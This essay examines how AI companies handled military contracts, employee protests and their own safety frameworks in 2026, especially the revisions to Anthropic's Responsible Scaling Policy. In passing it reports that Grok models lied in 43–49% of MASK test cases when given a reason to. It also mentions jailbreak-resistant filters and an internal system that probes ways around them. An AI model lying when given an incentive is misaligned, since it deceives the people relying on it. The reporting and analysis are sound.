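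Rivalry as an explanation fits Google best. Google was the last of the three companies to drop its ban and the last of the three model-makers to sign an agreement for classified work, each time after competitors had done so. Rivalry fits OpenAI's 2024 decision to drop its ban less well, because Google still had its pledge and Meta still had its ban.

Direct revenue looks too small to explain much of these companies' behaviour. A $200 million contract over two years averages $25 million a quarter, or 0.25% of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and about 0.02% of Alphabet's. The classified deals may be worth more, and a company may hope that a small contract will lead to a large one, as Maven did for Palantir. The government's goodwill is probably worth more to these companies than the contracts, since the government also decides on export licences and antitrust cases.

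Of the possible reasons for loosening their limits, Google and Meta came closest to citing fear of China. In Google's case, the timing doesn't show whether that fear or US politics drove the decision. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a model that rivalled the best American ones on January 20, 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration, and Google dropped its pledges fifteen days later. OpenAI did not mention China or any other adversary when it removed its ban in 2024, but by 2026 it was citing "growing threats from potential adversaries" as a reason to supply the military.

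A company that fears China has a reason to help the American military, but that fear does not explain why it would also drop its limits on the surveillance of Americans. Anthropic gave up hundreds of millions of dollars in sales over its concerns about China, and five months later it still refused Hegseth's terms.

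## Did customers and staff reward the refusal?

In the last week of February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the Pentagon opposite answers within about a day of each other. The weeks that followed were something like a natural experiment on whether refusing dangerous uses is good business. If it is, Anthropic should have gained customers and OpenAI should have lost some.

Consumers reacted at once. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives estimates from Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use. On Saturday, February 28, the day after OpenAI signed the deal, US uninstalls of ChatGPT were 295% higher than the day before. US downloads of Claude rose 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday, when Claude reached the top of Apple's US App Store. On Monday, Claude had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

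### What the percentages hide

A 295% rise means almost four times as many uninstalls as on Friday, but Lee does not give Friday's number. If 10,000 Americans normally remove the app each day, about 30,000 extra people removed it on Saturday, and if 100,000 normally do, about 300,000 extra people did. Even 300,000 would be about 0.03% of the 900 million people worldwide who were using ChatGPT every week.

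Daily changes are also erratic. To show how unusual 295% was, Lee says that the daily change in uninstalls had averaged 9% over the previous 30 days. The number probably swung up and down rather than growing by 9% every day, which would have multiplied it thirteenfold in a month. A count that doubles one day and halves the next has an average daily rise of 25%, although it hasn't grown at all.

Longer comparisons are more useful. By Lee's figures, average daily uninstalls from February 28 to March 3 were three times the average for the previous 30 days, so those four days added about eight days' worth of ordinary uninstalls. The number of Americans using ChatGPT each day fell 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday, but it was only 2% lower than a week earlier, so most of the fall was probably the usual weekend dip.

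Claude's gains look large partly because Claude was small. Its daily US users grew by about 27% over the three days to Sunday, but ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's. If that ratio held in the United States, and all of Claude's new users had left ChatGPT, OpenAI would have lost less than 0.5% of its audience there.

### Other reasons to download Claude

Claude was climbing the App Store rankings before the dispute. It was 124th on January 28, according to Lee. In early February Anthropic ran Super Bowl ads that mocked OpenAI for putting ads in ChatGPT. Claude ranked 42nd before they came out and stayed in the top ten afterwards, according to *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). But Lee's figures put Claude more than 20 places below first on February 22, two weeks after the game. On either account, Claude had made most of its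 climb before Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, and some of it before the Super Bowl ads. However, the last few places are the hardest to gain, because the top apps have far more downloads.

Around the same weekend, Anthropic released a feature that let people import their saved information from another chatbot, which made switching easier. Some people gave a different reason for leaving ChatGPT, a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political group that supports Trump, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*.

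Google was not part of the dispute, so downloads of its Gemini app give a rough measure of general interest in AI that weekend. Gemini's US downloads rose 9%, compared with a usual daily rise of 2%. General interest therefore explains only a small part of Claude's increases of 37% and 51%, and the dispute probably explains most of the rest.

Some of that was publicity, though, which a quiet refusal would not have brought. When Google withdrew from the drone contest and blamed a lack of resources, consumers had no reason to reward it. Customers can only reward a refusal they hear about, but Judge Lin found that the government punished Anthropic for making its refusal public.

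### How much of the shift lasted

Some of the new users paid. Claude's in-app subscription revenue rose 28% on Friday and 25% on Saturday, a combined 60%. Paying for a subscription is better evidence of support than downloading a free app, although monthly subscriptions are easy to cancel.

ChatGPT kept growing anyway. Sensor Tower estimated that the ChatGPT app passed 1 billion monthly users in May, according to ICT Business' *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Monthly Users in Record Time*. By late July it had close to 1 billion weekly users, up from 900 million in late February, and OpenAI later announced that it had passed 1 billion active users, CTV News reported.

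OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). It missed that target two months before it signed the Pentagon contract. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* dates the slowdown to the autumn of 2025, when users disliked the new GPT-5 model and competition increased. The boycott may have slowed growth a little more, but growth continued. Zou's June survey found that Claude was still a much smaller consumer product than ChatGPT.

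The backlash may have had more effect on OpenAI's contract than on its user numbers. On Monday, March 2, Altman wrote that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*. The same day, OpenAI amended the contract to restrict the use of purchased data about Americans. Besides angry users, Altman faced lawyers who were criticising the contract's wording and an all-staff meeting planned for the next day. But if users helped bring about the amendment, complaining to OpenAI did more to limit surveillance than switching to Claude.

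### Business customers and government work

Businesses matter more to Anthropic than consumers do, and their first reaction was alarm. On March 10, the day after Anthropic sued, its lawyer told Lin that more than 100 business customers had contacted the company with doubts about continuing to work with it. A financial services company had also paused talks on a $50 million contract, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool*. These customers did not necessarily disapprove of the refusal. Hegseth had just announced his wider ban, and many of them could not risk him enforcing it.

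Anthropic also expected to lose government work. It said in its complaint that agencies were already cancelling contracts (Fortune, 2026). Krishna Rao, the finance chief, estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue from Defense Department work alone were at risk. Rao warned that the overall damage would be "almost impossible to reverse", according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*.

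These were forecasts, and Anthropic had a reason to make them high, since a court is more likely to suspend a government measure early if the harm would be hard to undo. Rao's company-wide estimate of "multiple billions" also depended on how many customers took Hegseth's ban literally, and the government soon abandoned the broadest version of the ban.

Anthropic did lose most of its military work. In mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026). But Microsoft, which had built Anthropic's products into services for the Pentagon, supported Anthropic in court. It filed a brief about the urgent costs that the ban would impose on contractors, according to S&P Global. A customer that has built its own product on a model has a financial reason to defend the supplier, whether or not it shares the supplier's views on surveillance.

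Anthropic's revenue shows no sign of the collapse the company feared. The table combines the second- and third-quarter figures from Nolan with the half-year total of $16.3 billion from *Anthropic posts nearly $17bn in third-quarter revenue* (Kitson, 2026).

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Main events |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | about $4.7 billion | – | Refusal and designation, in the last five weeks |
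| Second | $11.6 billion | 144% | Export order takes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June |
| Third | $17.0 billion | 47% | Appeals court upholds the designation on September 25 |

Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the first full quarter after the designation. That growth was probably not a reward for the refusal, because the company was already doing well with businesses. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributed Anthropic's lead over OpenAI and xAI largely to its early focus on business customers.

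The growth also doesn't prove that the refusal cost little. Anthropic took in $33.3 billion in the first nine months of the year. A loss of $2 billion would have been about 6% of that, small enough to go unnoticed in a company growing so quickly. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of the government's actions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). But companies word such warnings broadly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this one, like the one about reputational harm, is poor evidence of how much Anthropic has lost.

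### Why growth slowed in the third quarter

The refusal probably didn't cause the slowdown. Business customers were most worried in March, but sales grew faster at that time than in the summer. The appeals ruling might have worried them again, but it came only five days before the third quarter ended.

The export order is a slightly better candidate. Customers lost access to Anthropic's two newest models for more than two weeks in June, so some may have signed with another supplier or delayed a purchase. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the government could issue another such order. But the Commerce Department probably issued this one independently of the Pentagon dispute.

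Model quality fits the timing better. Mowshowitz names Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as Anthropic's unpopular models and Astra as OpenAI's strong competitor, and OpenAI's sales recovered at about the same time. Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, points out that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beats Claude Opus 5.5 on several benchmarks, but it can't explain the quarter's results because Google released it in late October, after the quarter had ended.

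Anthropic also cut prices and gave discounts, which reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, and with the same usage, growth would have been about 52% instead of 47%, so the price cuts and discounts account for little of the fall from 144%.

Part of the fall in percentage growth is arithmetic, because a company that has just more than doubled its sales in three months needs a much larger increase to do it again. Anthropic added about $6.9 billion in revenue in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third. The dollar increase shrank by roughly a fifth, far less than the percentage growth rate did.

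### What employee protests changed

Employees have won a bigger change than customers, but that was in 2018, when thousands of Google staff signed a letter against Project Maven and about a dozen resigned. Google responded with a ban on weapons work that lasted almost seven years, though the Pentagon continued the project with Palantir.

The protests of 2026 achieved less. Employees of Google and OpenAI signed open letters asking their companies to refuse the kinds of military use that Anthropic had refused. OpenAI signed its contract anyway, and Google followed in April. But OpenAI tightened its terms after the deal became public, perhaps partly because it was worried about its own employees.

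Dozens of researchers and engineers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind also filed a brief in Anthropic's lawsuit. Writing in a personal capacity, they warned that the designation set a dangerous precedent for American technology companies, according to S&P Global. Lin ruled in Anthropic's favour, but she based her main finding largely on the government's memo and conduct, so the brief probably had little effect on the result.

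Google had less to lose by satisfying its staff in 2018, when Maven was a small contract and the Pentagon did not threaten to cut Google off from other customers. By April 2026, Google had seen the government try to do that to Anthropic. In the formula, unhappy employees count against accepting a contract, but Hegseth had added a large penalty for refusing one.

Researchers who objected to military work also had fewer employers to choose from, since most of Anthropic's main competitors had signed classified agreements by May. Anthropic, the obvious alternative, had permitted most military uses of Claude and wanted to keep the Pentagon as a customer. A researcher who opposed all military work would have had to work outside the leading companies, and probably give up access to the newest models.

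The July statement on slowing AI development, the year's largest staff appeal, eventually drew more than 1,300 signatures. But its signers did not ask any company to turn away business, and it put little pressure on Amodei, who signed it willingly.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Refusing the Pentagon did not protect Anthropic from criticism by one of its own researchers. In early September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years working on how to train AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in a social media post. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*).

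Coxon objected to the race to build AI that can improve itself. He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully understood what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. On this view, turning down one customer's demands does little good if the company keeps building more dangerous models as fast as it can.

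Two senior Anthropic researchers publicly supported parts of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

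Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with his concerns and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. There is less evidence that Coxon changed any decision at Anthropic. Amodei called for a slower pace across the industry that month, but he had already signed the July statement. Anthropic's share sale in November was still the largest on record.

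One researcher's departure does little harm to a company, and Coxon also urged others to "call for different conditions". If a large group left together, they could delay a model, which a consumer boycott could not do. But the argument that keeps Anthropic in the race also applies to a worried researcher. Someone less worried may replace anyone who resigns, and the company then loses an internal critic. Hubinger and Marks made their criticisms while still working at Anthropic.

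## Have companies kept their safety promises when rivals did not match them?

Coxon said that fear of less responsible rivals kept Anthropic's staff racing. The same fear has led the company to rework its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic has published every version since 2023, so anyone can compare its original promises with its current ones.

### The promise Anthropic made in 2023

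In the first version, Anthropic (2023) sorted models by how dangerous their abilities were into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, and required more safeguards at higher levels. The levels were loosely based on the US government's safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Anthropic placed Claude 2, then its newest model, at ASL-2, for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but don't yet pose a risk of catastrophe. An ASL-3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Before training one, Anthropic had to have security in place to prevent criminals from stealing it. Before releasing one, it had to have outside experts try, and fail, to get dangerous help from the model.

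Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards were not ready. It would test its models every three months, and also whenever their effective computing power (which counts better methods as well as more chips) had quadrupled. It designed the tests to trigger a warning while a model would still need six times as much effective computing power to become dangerous. Testing at every fourfold increase should therefore have triggered the warning before a model reached that point.

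Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It has since dropped that promise from the policy, and it now has hundreds of billions of dollars in computing contracts that it cannot cancel.

Anthropic's 2023 policy gave it almost no room to relax its safety rules because of what rivals did. The company said it would ignore other companies' models when it measured the danger of its own, because the fact that theirs posed a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The only exception was for an extreme emergency. For example, if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to stop it, Anthropic might loosen its rules after consulting governments.

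### How the exception widened

In October 2024 Anthropic extended the exception from rogue states to any competitor. In a footnote to the new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company said it might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. The rival had to be creating a serious risk for the world, but a catastrophe no longer had to be imminent. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add only a little to the danger, which was the marginal risk argument it had rejected thirteen months earlier. If it lowered its safeguards, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and to press the US government for regulation.

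Most readers of the 2024 version would have concluded that Anthropic had promised to pause, but a footnote on page 12 could undo that promise. The main text still sounded strict. If Anthropic could neither meet a standard nor find a stopgap that worked as well, it would withdraw the model from customers or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It would also stop training any equally capable model until its security met the standard.

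| Version | If safeguards are not ready | How rivals' conduct matters |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release | Anthropic may loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Use a stopgap, withdraw the model or pause training | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause | Anthropic promises to delay only if it is clearly ahead or all its close rivals have strong safeguards |

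### Did Anthropic keep the promise while it lasted?

Anthropic mostly kept to the policy while doing so was manageable. On its web page about the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists four lapses from the first year, all of which it considered minor. For example, one round of tests finished three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. The company responded to the late tests by doubling the time allowed between rounds to six months.

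The first demanding test of such a promise came in May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer make a good case that its newest models would not help novices make chemical or biological weapons. It switched on its ASL-3 protections, which included filters that block requests about such weapons. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on the policy, writes that the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without something very like the policy. Engineers had to make the filters cheap enough to run, other staff had to deal with customers whose legitimate requests were blocked, and Anthropic's cloud partners had to run the filters too. Anthropic did this without strong evidence that the danger was real.

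In the same month, Anthropic also made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet by deciding that it did not have to stop sophisticated employees from stealing a model. It argued that the main danger was large numbers of people misusing a jailbroken model, and that theft by a few insiders would hardly affect this. That may be right, but Anthropic narrowed the standard just as it had to comply with it.

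The higher levels would have been far more burdensome. Karnofsky says people generally understood them to require protection against thieves backed by foreign states. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance its models would need this protection within two years. He saw no way to provide it in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Anthropic removed the promise before it had to decide whether to do either.

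### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum. The timing was probably a coincidence, because Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been pushing for it for about a year. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, compare it with the earlier versions. Anthropic removed:

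- its general commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable
- the safety levels above ASL-3
- its commitment to secure future models against theft by hostile states, which became a recommendation for the whole industry
- a threshold for models that could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, which would have required the company to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level
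- radiological and nuclear weapons as risk categories.

Two weeks before it removed the researcher threshold, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it. The company admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. Despite its conclusion, it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including the ASL-3 protections, which it now promises to maintain whatever its rivals do. It also kept an officer responsible for the policy, a way for staff to report breaches anonymously, and a yearly outside check on whether it follows its procedures.

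The main additions were about openness. Every three to six months, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report on its models, including unreleased ones that pose significantly greater risks than those already covered. It must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. If its decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic also publishes a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of nonbinding goals.

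Williams and Freund point out that the rewrite also changed Anthropic's starting point. The company used to plan for strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not match them. It now plans for weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

### When Anthropic still promises to wait

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has an appendix of clauses about competitors that cover three scenarios.

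| Scenario | What must be true | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no rival will soon have one | Delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Rivals have strong safeguards | Strong evidence shows that every rival with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does |
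| A rival has a better safeguard | Strong evidence shows that the safeguard is significantly better and would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the rival | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first two promises apply only to "highly capable" models. To meet that definition, Anthropic's models would have to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI would have to be dramatically speeding up its own development. For the second test, Anthropic looks for progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace it has seen without much help from AI. If AI's effective computing power grew ninefold in a year at that earlier pace, it would now have to grow about 81-fold in a year. In July, Anthropic added that the test would not be met if AI made research much faster but other factors slowed overall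 progress by as much. If AI is speeding up its own development as much as Amodei says, the company may soon have to decide whether the test has been met.

Anthropic itself decides whether each scenario applies. It concedes that it often won't know enough about its rivals and will have to use its "best judgment". That gives it a lot of discretion, because a company that wants to go ahead can find reasons to doubt that its lead is clear or that every rival is careful. In most cases, its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy also decide whether its safety argument is good enough.

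The promises also leave a large gap. Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all about to build highly capable models, and one rival has weak safeguards. The first promise doesn't apply because Anthropic is not clearly ahead, and the second doesn't apply because one rival's safeguards are weak. The third might apply if the other rival has a better safeguard, but it never requires a delay. Anthropic has therefore promised to wait mainly when waiting would hurt it least, because it is well ahead or its rivals are being careful too. In the race models, companies have the most reason to cut corners when the contest is close. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but it does not promise to.

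### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic's first reason for giving up the promise was a collective action problem. In the February text of the policy, it argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened, so it was responding to a problem it expected.

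The argument is partly right. In Gan's model, one company slowing down reduces the risk, but much less than a common rule does. A pause makes the world less safe only if the harm from rivals getting ahead outweighs the benefit of one fewer company racing. Anthropic did not estimate either in the policy.

Its second reason is that the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger hugely expensive safeguards or a pause. This incentive matters more because test results are often unclear. In its announcement of the new version, Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" for biological weapons. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it cannot show that the risk is low. But a large laboratory trial did not settle whether the risk was high, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time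 they finish. Karnofsky writes that Anthropic's assessments of the higher thresholds seemed to be under "distortive pressure".

This second reason is more persuasive, partly because it is embarrassing for Anthropic to admit. But it equally supports a different remedy, which was to let outsiders with nothing to lose from a pause decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic instead removed most of the consequences of crossing it. The company still has some incentive to avoid classing a model as highly capable, because doing so can trigger a delay or an outside review.

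Anthropic also blamed politics. It had hoped that reaching a dangerous threshold would help persuade governments to act, but found that Washington had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Karnofsky doubts that a pause by Anthropic alone would have changed this. He thinks people would mostly have seen it as a false alarm while the evidence of danger remained unclear.

### Did Anthropic break its word?

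In November, days before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. The Next Web reported that the organisers cited the February decision among their reasons.

Anthropic can answer that it always had the right to revise the policy, that it followed its own procedure, and that the 2024 footnote had warned readers. But Karnofsky accepts that people could easily think Anthropic had committed to pausing alone, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". Critics also argue that a promise offers little protection if the company can withdraw it when it becomes expensive. This objection is strong because the purpose of committing to a pause in advance was to limit what Anthropic could do later, under pressure. The commitment failed to do that, even if Anthropic was open about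 dropping it.

Williams and Freund reach a mixed verdict. They disliked the new version at first, mainly because of the lost pause commitment, but became more positive as they studied it. In their view Anthropic had three options:

1. It could keep the promise and pause when necessary, which would mean falling behind.
2. It could keep the promise and use the 2024 exception when the time came. It would then have had a reason to claim that its models added little risk, even if they added a lot.
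3. It could drop the promise, explain why and become more open in other ways.

They prefer the third option because they think being honest about constraints is better than making a commitment the company won't keep. They particularly value the reports on unreleased models, which no other leading developer explained in such a structured way at the time.

They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a clear promise to pause would have caused an outcry, but a Risk Report that admits high risks while justifying a release probably won't. They also note that Anthropic sets its own goals and assesses its own progress, and they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added openness.

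Their verdict relies on a prediction that Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway. If that prediction is right, the public lost little when Anthropic dropped its original promise, but the promise was also worth much less than it appeared.

### Restraint that no promise required

Anthropic has tightened some of its rules since February. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. It has also met some of its own goals, including building an internal system that finds ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it did this in October, almost three months early. However, these steps did little to reduce Anthropic's lead over rivals.

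Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that on November 30 Anthropic delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to make the weights harder to steal and improve the models' alignment (how reliably they follow human intentions and values). It could extend the delay in January if it was not satisfied. It was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, after moving dozens in previous months.

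*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delay to the model's release rather than its training. It also quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had held back some other launches because its misuse filters were not good enough for more capable models, and that it had limited its own employees' use of one model while it improved its monitoring.

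The account of these decisions does not suggest that a competitor clause forced them. Amodei called the six-week delay proactive and did not make it conditional on rivals doing the same. According to Johnson, however, he suggested that Anthropic would not stand by while competitors passed it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes one way he tries to set off a "race to the top". When someone turns down a rival's job offer because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to tell the rival why. He writes that rivals almost always become much more interested in the practice after hearing this from a few candidates, but he names no examples.

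Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, so investors did not punish the delay. Under the reputation argument, we would expect this rise if investors value caution. But one morning's share price is weak evidence, and some investors may have bought shares because of rumours over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

The delay is also short compared with the years that Karnofsky thought the old policy might require. Amodei wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a delay of only 14 days on its own. This shows that it will give up some time without a guarantee from its rivals, but not that it would sacrifice its position among the leading companies.

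### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI added a competitor clause to its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework*, in April 2025. If a rival releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires of itself. It must first confirm that the rival has really done this, and then meet three conditions:

- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
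- OpenAI must announce publicly that it is making the change.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to support this claim.

The last condition sets a minimum standard, which Anthropic's 2024 exception lacked. If every company followed it, no company's safeguards could fall below those of the most careless one. The minimum would still drop whenever a new rival entered with weaker safeguards, and OpenAI itself would judge whether its own remained better. The first condition is also hard to apply because, as Williams and colleagues warned, companies struggle to compare their own models' risks with a rival's.

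The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* included a vaguer condition. It recommended some safeguards for the whole industry and said that Google's own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. OpenAI has to announce when it uses its competitor clause, but Google could decline to adopt a safeguard and outsiders might not notice.

The same version also tightened Google's framework by adding a threshold for models that could manipulate people's beliefs on a large scale and extending safety reviews to some models that Google uses only internally. In July 2025, OpenAI applied its stronger biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent, a product that can carry out tasks on a computer, as a precaution, without definite proof that the model could help a novice make a weapon. Anthropic had made a similar choice two months earlier. The order fits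 a race to the top, but both companies were responding to the same improvement in their models and might have acted independently.

### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI set a limit that outsiders could check. It published a draft framework in February 2025 and planned to finish it within three months, but missed that deadline. The version that it released in August committed it to keep a model's dishonesty rate below 50% on a test called MASK. The test gives a model a reason to lie, for instance by telling it to promote a company, then compares its answer with what it says when it has no such reason.

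Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, had a dishonesty rate of 43%. Grok 4.1, released in November 2025, was less honest on this test, with a rate of 49% in the mode where it reasons before answering, but it still met the limit. The limit is very lenient, since it lets a model lie in almost half of the test cases, and xAI's best model already met it when the company chose it.

A numerical limit like xAI's still has an advantage over Anthropic's standard of a "strong argument" that risk is contained, because anyone who runs the test can see whether xAI has complied, whereas Anthropic's executives decide whether Anthropic's argument is strong. Ideally, a company would set a clear limit that is strict enough to require some sacrifice. Companies have an obvious reason to avoid such a limit, because outsiders could easily tell if they broke it.

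### The wider record

Safety frameworks mostly concern future dangers, so a company can go years without having to act on one. The eight commitments that sixteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024 applied immediately. They included testing models before release, protecting model weights and helping people recognise AI-generated content.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into a detailed scoring guide and looked for public evidence that each of sixteen companies had met them. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven got zero on this measure, so the other five averaged about 54%.

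These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company with excellent security might say little about it to avoid helping thieves, and would then score badly. But the public can't tell that company apart from one that did nothing, so reputation gives a company little reason to keep this promise.

The Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's campaign group, grades companies more broadly in its *AI Safety Index*. For the summer 2025 edition, it collected evidence on 33 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment and governance, and asked a panel of independent experts to grade seven companies.

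| Company | Overall grade, summer 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C |
| Google DeepMind | C− |
| xAI | D |
| Meta | D |
| Zhipu AI | F |
| DeepSeek | F |

The experts gave no company better than a D for its plans to keep extremely capable AI under control. They graded the companies before Anthropic removed its pause commitment, so the grades do not reflect that change.

The index deserves caution because the institute campaigns for stricter regulation and chose both the indicators and the panel. An overall grade also depends on how much weight each area gets, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a published whistleblowing policy matters as much as a good test for biological risks. Like the White House study, the index relies heavily on disclosure, which may be unfair to the two Chinese companies, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek, because they work under different laws and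 customs about what firms publish. The order of the companies is probably more informative than the exact grades.

Neither study could compare companies that made promises with similar companies that made none, but an older study of the chemical industry could. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. The American industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental principles that all its members had to adopt. At first the programme had no outside inspections and no real penalty for members that ignored the principles.

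King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members between 1987 and 1996, adjusting for plant size and the type of chemicals made. Members improved no faster than non-members, and some results suggested that they improved more slowly. Heavier polluters were also more likely to be members, perhaps because they had the most to gain from the programme's reputation. King and Lenox concluded that an industry has difficulty regulating itself without explicit sanctions, because some companies will benefit from the shared reputation without improving their own performance.

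AI companies' frameworks resemble early Responsible Care in this respect, although a few state laws now require developers to follow the frameworks they publish. An AI company may also suffer more for breaking a promise than a chemical firm did for ignoring a shared code, because each company writes its own framework under its own name. But King and Lenox could expose the failure of Responsible Care only because American law required factories to report their toxic emissions, whether or not they had joined the program. Researchers have no comparable record of how often AI companies skip a test, weaken a filter or release a model over their own staff's objections.

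## Do companies hold back models that could do serious harm?

Outsiders can judge a company's restraint without its internal records when it announces a powerful model but declines to sell it to the public. They can see how long the company waits, whom it gives access in the meantime, and whether a rival releases a comparable model first.

### GPT-2, an early staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. It withheld the full version because it feared people would use it for spam, fake news and impersonation. Instead it published the weights of a version less than a tenth of the size, then larger ones in May and August, while it looked for misuse. It published the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

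Many researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger of GPT-2 to attract attention. The company gave up little revenue by delaying the full model's release for nine months, because it had no product based on GPT-2 to sell. The delay also didn't keep the technology out of circulation that long, since two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy of the full model in August.

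OpenAI could not have withdrawn GPT-2 once it had published the weights. AI companies now usually keep the weights of their best models private and serve customers over the internet, so they can set different limits for different customers and change them later.

### Who could use Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon and wanted the people who maintain important software to have a head start.

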